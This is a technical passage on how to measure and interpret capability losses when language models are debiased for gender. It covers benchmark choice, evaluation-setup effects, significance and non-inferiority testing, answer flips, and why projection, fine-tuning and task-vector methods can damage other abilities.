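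Likelihood tests such as ARC can miss damage to the model's writing. A model that repeats itself or loses track of a calculation may still rank four short answers correctly. In a comparison by Lan and colleagues, BiasEdit lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 2 points on ARC-Challenge but by 22 on GSM8K, from 84.15% to 62.09%. Phi-4-mini instead lost 24 points on ARC-Challenge and 4 on GSM8K. Lan and colleagues used flexible extraction, so a change of answer format is unlikely to explain the whole GSM8K loss on Llama.

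Extra training can also affect scores on the two kinds of test differently. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) trained small models to write the label of the correct answer. These models did consistently worse when the evaluators ranked the answer texts by probability instead. A debiasing method that trains a model on chat replies could have a similarly uneven effect.

### What the other tests add

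The table lists the tests most often used with ARC in debiasing papers. Each count covers only the part of the dataset that evaluators normally use.

| Test | Task | Items | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Combine a science fact with everyday knowledge | 500 | 25% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and mathematics | 14,042 | 25% |
| PIQA | Choose the better way to reach a practical goal | 1,838 | 50% |
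| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 500 | 50% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 3,270 | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a text | 10,042 | 25% |
| GSM8K | Write out the solution to an arithmetic problem | 1,319 | about 0% |

These tests cover a wider range of abilities, though few of their questions depend on gender. Some papers use only a small sample. Oba, Kaneko and Bollegala (*In-Contextual Gender Bias Suppression for Large Language Models*, 2023) debiased three models by placing sentences such as "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist" before the input. They checked for side effects on 100 items each from COPA and HellaSwag and found losses of up to 7 points, a net change of seven questions out of 100.

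### How far the setup moves the score

Published scores for the same model vary widely. The first two rows below are ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected from other sources, and the third is from MMLU tests by Biderman and colleagues.

| Change in setup | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no solved examples in the prompt to 25 | Llama 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 45.9% | 53.1% |
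| From hidden options to options with letters | Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 60.2% | 78.6% |
| From scoring answer texts to scoring letters | Mistral 7B, MMLU | 48.3% | 58.6% |

A software update can cause the change in the last row, because versions of the harness before 0.4.0 scored MMLU by the answer texts. Someone who tested a base model on an old version and its debiased copy on a new one could mistake the effect of the update for a 10-point gain from debiasing.

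Normalisation matters too, though often less. Biderman and colleagues measured a raw score of 43.5% for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge with no examples, while Meta's normalised score was 45.9%. For instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, testers must also choose whether to put each question in the model's chat format. The debiased copy needs the same format as the original, which is the instruction-tuned model rather than the earlier pretrained one.

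Comparing scores from different test setups can exaggerate the loss from debiasing. Meta reported 56.0% on ARC-Challenge for LLaMA 65B, but Limisiewicz and colleagues measured 44.5% for the same model and 40.5% after applying DAMA. The loss is 4.0 points by their own measurements, but it would appear to be 15.5 points if the debiased model were compared with Meta's figure.

Even when all models are tested in the same setup, how they compare can depend on which setup is used. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two reasonable setups and got largely opposite orders. A loss that appears in several setups is therefore more convincing than one that appears in only one.

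### Floor and ceiling effects

A test can't show much of a loss if the base model already scores near chance. LLaMA 7B scored 30.3% on MMLU, only 5.3 points above guessing. Its score of 30.8% after debiasing with DAMA is therefore weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge.

Rescaling the score makes the problem visible:

share of the possible gain over chance = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

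On this scale, LLaMA 7B scored 7.1% on MMLU. The LoRA fine-tuning that Limisiewicz and colleagues used for comparison lowered its raw score to 26.6%, or 2.1% on this scale. That removed about 70% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, compared with 26% on ARC-Challenge, even though the raw loss was smaller on MMLU (3.7 points) than on ARC-Challenge (4.5 points).

A model that scores near 100% on a benchmark may favor the right answer to most questions by such a wide margin that moderate damage changes few answers. Gu and colleagues measured 93.7% for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge in 2024, so the stronger models of 2026 have little room to improve on that test. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, and the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score.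 In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language model benchmarks no longer reliably separate the best models.

Hiding the answer options from a model lowers the highest score it can realistically reach, which can make a test look harder than it is. Lan and colleagues report 62.54% for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge. They probably hid the options, since they normalised the scores, which is unnecessary when the answers are single letters. Even Llama 3 70B reached only 69.0% in this format, so the smaller model's score probably leaves less room for improvement than it seems to.

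Top scores on harder tests also approach the maximum quickly. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the benchmark tracker CodeSOTA listed a top score of 91.9% in April 2026. Scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 were much lower in July 2026, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed that model's 30.2% as the highest so far.

Most debiasing studies use models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which may score near chance on the hardest test, so it is rarely the best choice. Limisiewicz and colleagues learned little from MMLU about LLaMA 7B, but the test suits Llama 3 8B, which scored 66.6% in the tests by Gu and colleagues. Researchers can also mix easy and hard questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) combines ARC-Challenge with GPQA Diamond and science questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

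The same paper finds that correct solutions still carry information about ability. A language model's comparisons of pairs of correct solutions predicted performance on harder questions with about one-fifth the error of a baseline that used only scores. Researchers could use this method to compare a base model with its debiased copy on questions that both answer correctly, although it was unreliable for science and mathematics in some periods.

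### A minimal protocol

1. **Fix the setup.** Use the same harness version and configuration file for both models, including the prompt, examples, normalisation and chat format. Keep the hardware and batch size the same too, because Gu and colleagues note that these can flip an answer when two options are almost tied.
2. **Choose tests with room.** The base model should score well above chance and well below the highest score that the format allows.
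3. **Run one likelihood test and one generation test.** ARC-Challenge and GSM8K are a reasonable pair for models of about four to eight billion parameters. Run ARC-Challenge with and without the options in the prompt, and score GSM8K with both strict and flexible extraction.
4. **Save the answer to every question.** The harness has a setting for this. Researchers need these records to tell a real loss from chance, and reading some of them will often reveal a formatting problem.
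5. **Check that the intervention is active during the test.** A steering step that fails to run, or an adapter that switches on for few of the questions, will seem to cost nothing. Run a few prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" through the same test software and confirm that the pronoun probabilities differ from the base model's. Then count the test questions on which the option scores changed at all.

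Lan and colleagues' results for DSO, a method that steers the model's activations, show why this last check matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, DSO changed accuracy on BBQ, but its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores matched the base model's to two decimal places. Either the steering was too weak to change the results of those two tests, or it was not running during them. Saved log-probabilities would settle the question, because active steering would almost certainly change them at least slightly.

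## How can a real loss be told from noise?

A debiased model's score can fall by a point or two by chance alone. The best check is to compare the base and debiased models question by question, which can reveal losses that comparing overall scores would miss. But if 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, this comparison on ARC-Challenge reliably detects only losses of about 2.6 points or more. Showing that a method causes no meaningful loss requires a different test and usually more questions.

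### Three sources of variation

| What varies | Question it answers | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| The questions in the test | Would the loss appear on other questions of the same kind? | Use the answers to individual questions |
| The random seed of the debiasing run | Would the method cause the same loss if someone ran it again? | Repeat the debiasing with several seeds |
| The prompt and decoding | Would the loss appear with another prompt or another sampled answer? | Repeat the test on the same models |

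The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. It matters for claims about a debiasing method, but much less when deciding whether to release one finished model. A method that only adds a fixed instruction to the prompt has no seed.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "prediction noise", the variation in a model's answers to one question, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a test on the same questions and averaging the answers reduces only the prediction noise, and cannot show how much the choice of questions matters.

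### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score the model would get on the larger set. The table uses typical scores for small models.

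| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 70% | 0.9 points | ±1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 45% | 1.5 points | ±2.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 57% | 2.2 points | ±4.3 |
| COPA, 100-item version | 100 | 94% | 2.4 points | ±4.7 |

Debiasing papers often rely on tests of this size. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses both parts of ARC, OpenBookQA and a version of COPA to check whether its method reduces capability.

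The formula is valid only if the questions are independent, and questions that share a passage or a sentence template are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when he treated the questions on each passage as a cluster.

### Comparing the models question by question

The simplest way to compare two scores is to combine their standard errors:

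SE of the difference = √(SE_base² + SE_debiased²)

An unpaired comparison doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. A debiased model is a slightly altered copy of its base model, so the two tend to get the same questions wrong. A paired comparison removes this shared variation.

Suppose a base model answers 527 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions correctly. After debiasing, it loses 70 of those and gains 47 others:

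| | Debiased model right | Debiased model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 457 | 70 |
| **Base model wrong** | 47 | 598 |

The score falls from 45.0% to 43.0%, a net loss of 23 questions. Both models are right or both are wrong on the other 1,055 questions, so those questions provide no evidence about which model is better.

McNemar's test therefore uses only the 117 questions that changed. If debiasing had no effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The expected number of losses would be 58.5, with a standard deviation of √117 / 2, or 5.4. The actual 70 losses are 2.1 standard deviations above that. In general,

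z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = (70 − 47) / √117 = 2.1

When z is above 1.96, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for significance. Here that probability, the p-value, is about 0.03. The exact version of the test, which uses the coin-toss probabilities directly and is better for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.04.

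The unpaired comparison gives a standard error of 2.05 points and a z of about 0.96, which is far from significant. On the same data, pairing reduces the standard error to 0.92 points and gives a 95% interval for the loss of 0.2 to 3.8 points. The loss is therefore probably real, but it could be trivial or serious.

Perplexity also allows a paired comparison. Evaluators can subtract the base model's loss from the debiased model's on each document, then calculate the standard error of those differences. They should treat each document as one unit, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

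*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that reads saved answers from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, calculates confidence intervals, runs paired tests and corrects for multiple comparisons.

### The smallest loss a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a loss of a given size when the loss exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison in which a share q of answers switches between right and wrong, the smallest loss that meets this target is about

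smallest detectable loss = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(q / n)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and together they make 2.8. If 10% of answers switch on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, the smallest loss detectable with that power is 2.8 × √(0.10 / 1,172), or 2.6 percentage points.

| Test | 5% of answers switch | 10% switch | 20% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
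| OpenBookQA (500 questions) | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| ARC-Challenge (1,172) | 1.8 points | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| ARC-Easy (2,376) | 1.3 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| MMLU (14,042) | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

A debiasing method that changes more of a model's answers makes a given loss harder to detect. Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many questions. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference under plausible assumptions, and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000.

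A sample of 100 questions is enough to detect only very large losses. If ten answers change between right and wrong, at least nine must change to wrong for the exact test to reach significance. The 7-point loss that Oba and colleagues found on a sample of 100 questions would be significant if eight answers changed to wrong and one to right, but not if nine changed to wrong and two to right.

Small tests also exaggerate the losses they detect. In the ARC-Challenge example, a measured loss must be at least 1.8 points to be statistically significant, so if the true loss is one point, every significant loss will overstate it.

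### Showing that there is no meaningful loss

A non-significant result does not show that debiasing was harmless. If a method lowers ARC-Challenge accuracy by one point and 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, the paired test will detect the loss only about 19% of the time. The other 81% of studies could report "no significant loss" despite the real drop. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also warns that a confidence interval containing zero is not evidence that two methods perform alike.

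A non-inferiority test addresses the question directly. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the test then starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse and asks whether the data contradict it:

- **Null hypothesis:** the loss is at least as large as the margin.
- **Alternative:** the loss is smaller than the margin.

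At the 5% level, the debiased model passes if

observed loss + 1.645 × SE < margin

The test is one-sided because only losses matter, so the multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96. The left-hand side is also the upper end of a 90% confidence interval.

In the worked example, this upper limit is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.92, or 3.5 points, so the model clearly fails if the allowed loss is one point. It would fail even if it had gained as many correct answers as it lost, because the upper limit would still be 1.5 points. With no net change, ARC-Challenge can rule out a one-point loss only if no more than about 50 answers (4% of the test) switch. When 10% switch, researchers need about 6,200 questions for an 80% chance of showing that a harmless method lowers accuracy by less than one point.

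The choice of margin can decide the result. The worked example fails with a margin of 3 points and passes with 4, so researchers must fix the margin before they see the data, and they should justify it. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, less than the 5.2 points its models gain by growing from 3 to 7 billion parameters. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are costly.

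An equivalence test is easier to pass when its margin is wide. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, treats differences of up to 10 points as equivalent. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, which the paper calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A 10-point margin would be far too wide for debiasing, where the disputed losses are often only a few points.

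### Would another debiasing run give the same loss?

McNemar's test compares two particular models. A claim about a debiasing method must also account for differences between runs, which adding benchmark questions does not reduce.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. The table compares the standard deviation across seeds with the standard error from the choice of questions, which is calculated from their reported 95% intervals.

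| Test | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 points | 1.40 points |
| COPA, 100-item version | 2.15 points | 4.23 points |
| PIQA | 0.41 points | 1.02 points |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 points | 0.47 points |
| GSM8K | 0.41 points | 0.44 points |
| MMLU | 0.57 points | 0.37 points |

The choice of questions affects scores more than the seed does on most of these tests, but the seed matters more on MMLU because that test is so large. The models scored only 4% on GSM8K and close to chance on MMLU, so the figures for these two tests may not hold for better models.

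These seeds affected all of pretraining, so a short debiasing run would probably vary less. But if debiasing runs did vary by 0.8 points on ARC-Challenge, the standard error of the 2.0-point loss would rise from 0.92 to as much as 1.2 points, and z would fall to about 1.6. The loss would still be significant for that one model, but it would no longer be significant for the debiasing method in general.

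Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times with different random seeds, then trained each copy further on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns. They measured bias on Winogender, a pronoun test similar to WinoBias, as the correlation between a model's choices and the real gender make-up of 60 occupations. Before debiasing, this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. If a study compared one base model with a debiased model from another seed, the difference between seeds could hide the effect of debiasing or be mistaken for it.

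To account for both seeds and test items, Sellam and colleagues used a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the original 25, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the average difference between the debiased and base models on this sample, keeping each debiased model paired with its own base model.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of samples in which the difference has the opposite sign to the claimed effect.

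Debiasing lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy on Winogender fell by 0.4 points, which is not significant (p = 0.210). But these figures imply a standard error of about half a point, so even with 25 seeds, the true loss could be about one point.

Pretraining on swapped text from the start lowered the correlation by a further 0.064 compared with this method. The p-value for that difference was 0.005 when only the seeds were resampled, 0.053 when only the test items were resampled, and 0.132 when both were resampled. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

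Few debiasing studies could manage 25 runs, but they could estimate noise with less compute from nearby checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that ARC-Challenge accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. Across benchmarks, variation between checkpoints correlated strongly with variation between seeds. Researchers who debias by fine-tuning could test their last few checkpoints in the same way, though the paper studied only pretraining.

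### Variation from prompts and decoding

Some of a model's answers change between runs even when the model stays the same. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reran an uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counted the answers that changed. Debiasing researchers can do the same with the base model. If 1% of its answers change between these reruns, then changes in up to 1% of answers after debiasing are little evidence that debiasing had an effect.

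Near-ties between the top two tokens are one cause of noise. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the top two were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of steps, because the models stored token scores in a low-precision number format.

When a model samples its answers at random, as it may on GSM8K, evaluators can ask each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repeats help less and less because the variation between questions remains.

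Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples this variation, because partly reliable answers become either always right or always wrong. His advice doesn't apply to the usual way of scoring ARC, which involves no sampling.

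The measured loss can vary with the prompt, so evaluators can run both models with several reasonable prompts and calculate the loss for each prompt. Averaging these losses is better than choosing one prompt afterwards, which would let researchers pick the smallest loss.

### Several methods and several benchmarks

A study that compares six debiasing methods with the base model on five benchmarks makes 30 comparisons. Even if no method had any effect, an average of 1.5 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level.

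The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) applied it to 30 McNemar tests, so p-values had to be below 0.0017. The worked example's p-value of about 0.03 would be well above that threshold. The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 30, the next below 0.05 / 29, and so on until one fails.

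These corrections prevent false alarms, but they also make real losses easier to miss, so researchers should not rely on them to show that a debiasing method is safe. To support a claim of no meaningful loss on any of five benchmarks, the method must pass a non-inferiority test on each one. These tests need no correction because the claim fails if the method fails any of them.

Pooling the questions from several benchmarks gives a more precise estimate of the average loss. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA together have 4,048 questions. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error is 0.5 points and the smallest detectable loss is 1.4 points. If accuracy showed no net change, the upper limit on the loss would be 0.8 points. That would rule out a one-point loss, which ARC-Challenge has too few questions to do alone.

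Pooling questions across benchmarks gives large benchmarks more weight. If researchers added MMLU, it would supply 78% of the questions. They can instead weight each benchmark equally, but then the small tests add more noise. Either way, a gain on one benchmark can hide a loss on another, so researchers should also report each benchmark's result separately.

More questions do not always make a benchmark more useful. Heineman and colleagues measured the spread of scores across models relative to how much a model's score fluctuates during training. By this measure, a subset of 16 MMLU subjects separated models better than the full set of 57.

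Changing the score can help more. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, measured in bits per byte, raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 21.0 to 64.6 on ARC-Easy. However, a small drop in that probability may have no practical effect.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, show how to analyse many benchmarks together. They studied cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, and not gender bias. They steered the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B against four families of bias and measured the change in accuracy on 25 benchmarks. This gave 200 results, which they fitted with a mixed-effects regression:

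change in accuracy = baseline + effect of bias family + effect of model + benchmark offset + error

The regression includes an offset for each benchmark to account for differences in sensitivity to steering and for correlation between results from the same benchmark. In this regression, Qwen lost 7.7 points more than Llama on average (p < 0.001).

The losses behind that average differ sharply between bias families. Qwen lost 19.0 and 10.8 points when steered against the first two families but about one point or less against the others. Llama lost less than one point in every case. The regression uses the same gap between the models for all four families, so it predicts a 5.6-point loss for Llama on the first family, when Llama actually gained 0.1 points. Adding an interaction term would fix this by letting the gap vary by family.

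Intervention strength also explains much of the gap. Huang and colleagues used a steering factor of 0.1 for Llama throughout, but 2.2 and 1.8 for Qwen on the two families with large losses. The regression therefore cannot show that Qwen would lose more than Llama at equal strength.

Faulty baselines can also distort such averages. Before steering, Qwen scored only 1.5% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and it gained 21 points on average afterwards. Huang and colleagues suspect a formatting problem caused the low baseline, so the gain probably does not reflect better reasoning, but it still offsets real losses elsewhere in the average.

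The CogBias regression uses benchmark averages, so it gives a 14,000-question test no more influence than a 100-question one. A similar analysis of gender debiasing could use the answers to individual questions, with offsets for question, benchmark and seed, so that larger tests have more influence.

### Answer changes that cancel out

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied models compressed by storing their weights with fewer bits. They call an answer that switches between right and wrong a "flip". One compressed version of Llama 2 13B had exactly the same ARC-Challenge score as the original, but 6.31% of its answers had flipped, 37 from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right.

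Random damage to a model can correct as many answers as it spoils, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, 20% of wrong MMLU answers changed, compared with 13% of right ones. About 43% of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected from a random choice among the other options, because the correct option was often a close second.

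ARC-Challenge scores seem especially prone to noise. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) found that answers varied more between training seeds on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and PIQA than on MMLU. It attributes this to models giving some wrong options almost as much probability as the right one.

Balanced flips leave the average score unchanged, but they matter to a user who relied on one of the lost answers. Dutta and colleagues also found that larger models with more flips tended to write worse replies. One compressed version of Llama 2 70B lost only 0.45 points on MMLU, but its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4, fell from 7.43 to 6.80 out of 10. The evidence is limited, since some smaller models improved on MT-Bench after compression, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not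 lead to visible harm.

A useful measure of the side effects of gender debiasing is the number of flips on science questions, meaning answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Researchers should report the two kinds of flips separately and compare the total with the number of flips from rerunning the base model. If the method involves extra training, they should also count the flips in a matched-training control.

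Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because higher probabilities on some tokens offset lower ones on others. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, which grows with changes in either direction.

Felicio found that another measure, total variation, is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over a text. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, it closely matched the share of tokens for which the model's first choice changed (median ratio 1.05), so a total variation of 0.03 means that roughly 3% of first choices have changed. Felicio did not test debiased models, and total variation does not measure whether the new choices are worse.

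## Why can removing gender bias damage other abilities?

The weights and activations that link "nurse" to "she" also help a language model with grammar, facts and arithmetic, so a change aimed at that link can affect all of these. The amount of damage depends on the method, and the experiments suggest that much of it is avoidable.

### Projection: deleting a direction

Inside a model, each token is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that every layer updates. Projection methods look for directions in this space that carry gender and delete them. If the columns of a matrix B are those directions, each vector x becomes

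x′ = (I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ) x

The identity matrix I leaves x unchanged, and B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ extracts the part of x along the chosen directions. For a single direction v of length one, the projection reduces to x′ = x − (x · v)v. DAMA builds a projection into selected weight matrices instead of applying it to the activations.

Projection methods differ mainly in how they find B. SentenceDebias, from *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020), makes gender-swapped copies of natural sentences containing words such as "he" or "she". It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the versions differ most. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, deletes the directions the classifier used, and repeats the process on what is left.

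A deleted direction rarely encodes only gender. In an invented example, the first number in a vector is the sum of a gender signal and a seniority signal, and the second number is seniority alone. A man (gender 1) with seniority 2 has the vector (3, 2). Deleting the first direction gives (0, 2), which removes the gender signal but also the seniority signal in the first number, which later layers may have learned to use.

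*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that looks for the smallest change that hides gender from every linear classifier. For vectors X centred on zero and gender labels Z, it chooses the matrix P that

minimises E‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

With two genders, the solution is

x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the average male and female vectors, Σ is the covariance matrix and μ is the overall average. The fraction estimates the gender signal in x from all of its numbers together. In the example, if seniority is unrelated to gender, LEACE uses the second number to work out that only 1 of the 3 is gender, and returns (2, 2).

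INLP removes many more dimensions than LEACE. *LEACE* compared the two methods at erasing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT. INLP deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions and still left some of the information behind, while the LEACE method deleted 17. According to the same paper, applying INLP at several layers of a model turns its output into gibberish.

Even the smallest possible change reduces accuracy when a useful feature correlates with gender. The constraint forces every linear feature to have the same average for men and women. Most nurses are women, so a feature that detects nurses can't meet this condition and stay fully accurate. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, LEACE lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession,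 from 0.198 to 0.084.

Deleting more directions is a poor way to remove the bias that remains. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* on three sets of static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Deleting the first principal component brought direct bias, the average size of neutral words' projection onto the gender direction, close to zero. Deleting each further component distorted the relationships between words a little more. Yet associations between groups of words, such as female names and family terms, did not fall steadily, because they were spread over many dimensions.

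### Retraining: the weights drift

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and other kinds of fine-tuning change the weights in many small steps. A standard approximation shows why the size of the change matters. A trained base model sits near a minimum of its loss on ordinary text, so if Δ is the change in its weights,

rise in loss on ordinary text ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the damage, while the reduction in bias at first grows only in proportion to the change. A debiasing objective on its own gives training no reason to avoid the directions in which the loss curves most.

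The training text can change the weights in ways that harm a model's other abilities. Parihar and colleagues explain that swapping gendered words changes how often particular word sequences occur, and that a model fine-tuned on the resulting text learns these altered frequencies. For instance, swapping the pronoun in a sentence about pregnancy produces a sequence that is rare in natural writing.

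Training on a small debiasing corpus can also make a model forget rules that the corpus doesn't cover. *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization* (2023) gives the example "She is known for his way of being a doctor". A loss that only rewards balance between "his" and "her" rewards it even here, where the correct word after "she" is "her". To prevent this, the paper adds a loss for text that mentions a gender and keeps training the model on ordinary sentences.

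### Retention terms: paying the model to stay the same

A retention term is a part of the training objective that penalises changes to the model's behaviour on unrelated text. Chand and colleagues describe how BiasEdit, a weight-editing method, uses one. Small "editor" networks generate updates for selected weights, guided by two losses. The debiasing loss pushes the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions in StereoSet towards equal probability, while the retention loss is meant to keep the model's predictions for neutral completions unchanged.

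*BiasEdit* (2025) compares editing for gender with and without the retention loss:

| Model | Retention loss | Stereotype score after | Change in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | No | 52.55 | −52.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | Yes | 49.42 | −8.82 |
| Gemma-2B | No | 50.81 | −29.31 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | 48.59 | −4.78 |

All four stereotype scores are close to the target of 50, so the retention loss prevented most of the damage while barely weakening the debiasing. Without it, GPT-2 medium ended up worse than a random model, because a 52-point fall in LMS, even from a perfect 100, leaves a score below the 50 expected from guessing.

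Unlearning methods, which train a model to forget biased text, need this protection even more because their main loss has no natural stopping point. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), removing the retention loss cut the LMS of GPT-2 large by 35 points. Without it, the forgetting loss began to grow out of control after about 100 steps, reached more than twenty times its starting size and ruined the model. Removing a second safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also harmed the model, but much later in training.

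A similar result outside gender debiasing suggests that the problem is general. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) erased hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Without the retention term in the training loss, the model scored 23.6% on MMLU, slightly below chance. Removing either of the other two terms instead left it at 55% or more.

A retention term directly protects only the behaviour it measures. BiasEdit's retention term covers short StereoSet completions, which contain no arithmetic. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B still lost 22 points on GSM8K after debiasing with this method.

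### Subtracting a "bias vector"

Task-vector negation makes a model more biased first. Developers fine-tune the base model on stereotyped text, record how the weights changed, and then move the base model in the opposite direction:

τ = θ_biased − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base − λτ

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and the scaling factor λ sets how much of the vector τ is subtracted from them. Because τ contains everything the model learned from the biased text, including its topics, style and vocabulary, subtracting τ removes those too. One possible remedy is to train another copy of the model on anti-stereotyped versions of the same sentences and subtract only the difference between the two copies, which would cancel much of what they share.

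Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?*, built their vector from about 14,000 examples, a mix of StereoSet sentences and toxic online comments. They compared it with preference optimisation (DPO) and with PCGU, which updates only the weights whose gradients differ most between a stereotyped answer and its alternative. Their tests covered race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender. They measured bias with a t-value comparing perplexity on sentences about contrasting groups, with zero as the target.

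| Model | Method | Bias | Perplexity | Commonsense tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Base | 7.17 | 8.79 | 59.23% | 61.96% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Task vector | 5.34 | 9.47 | 51.05% | 55.83% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | DPO | 5.17 | 8.88 | 56.91% | 60.90% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | PCGU | 1.14 | 10.49 | 58.37% | 48.98% |
| OPT 6.7B | Base | 3.18 | 12.29 | 52.62% | 34.43% |
| OPT 6.7B | Task vector | 3.09 | 13.14 | 49.56% | 29.41% |
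| OPT 6.7B | DPO | 1.82 | 14.28 | 48.53% | 22.80% |

On LLaMA-2, the task vector did the most harm to commonsense reasoning. PCGU barely affected commonsense reasoning but lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by 13 points. Testing only one of these abilities would have missed the loss in the other.

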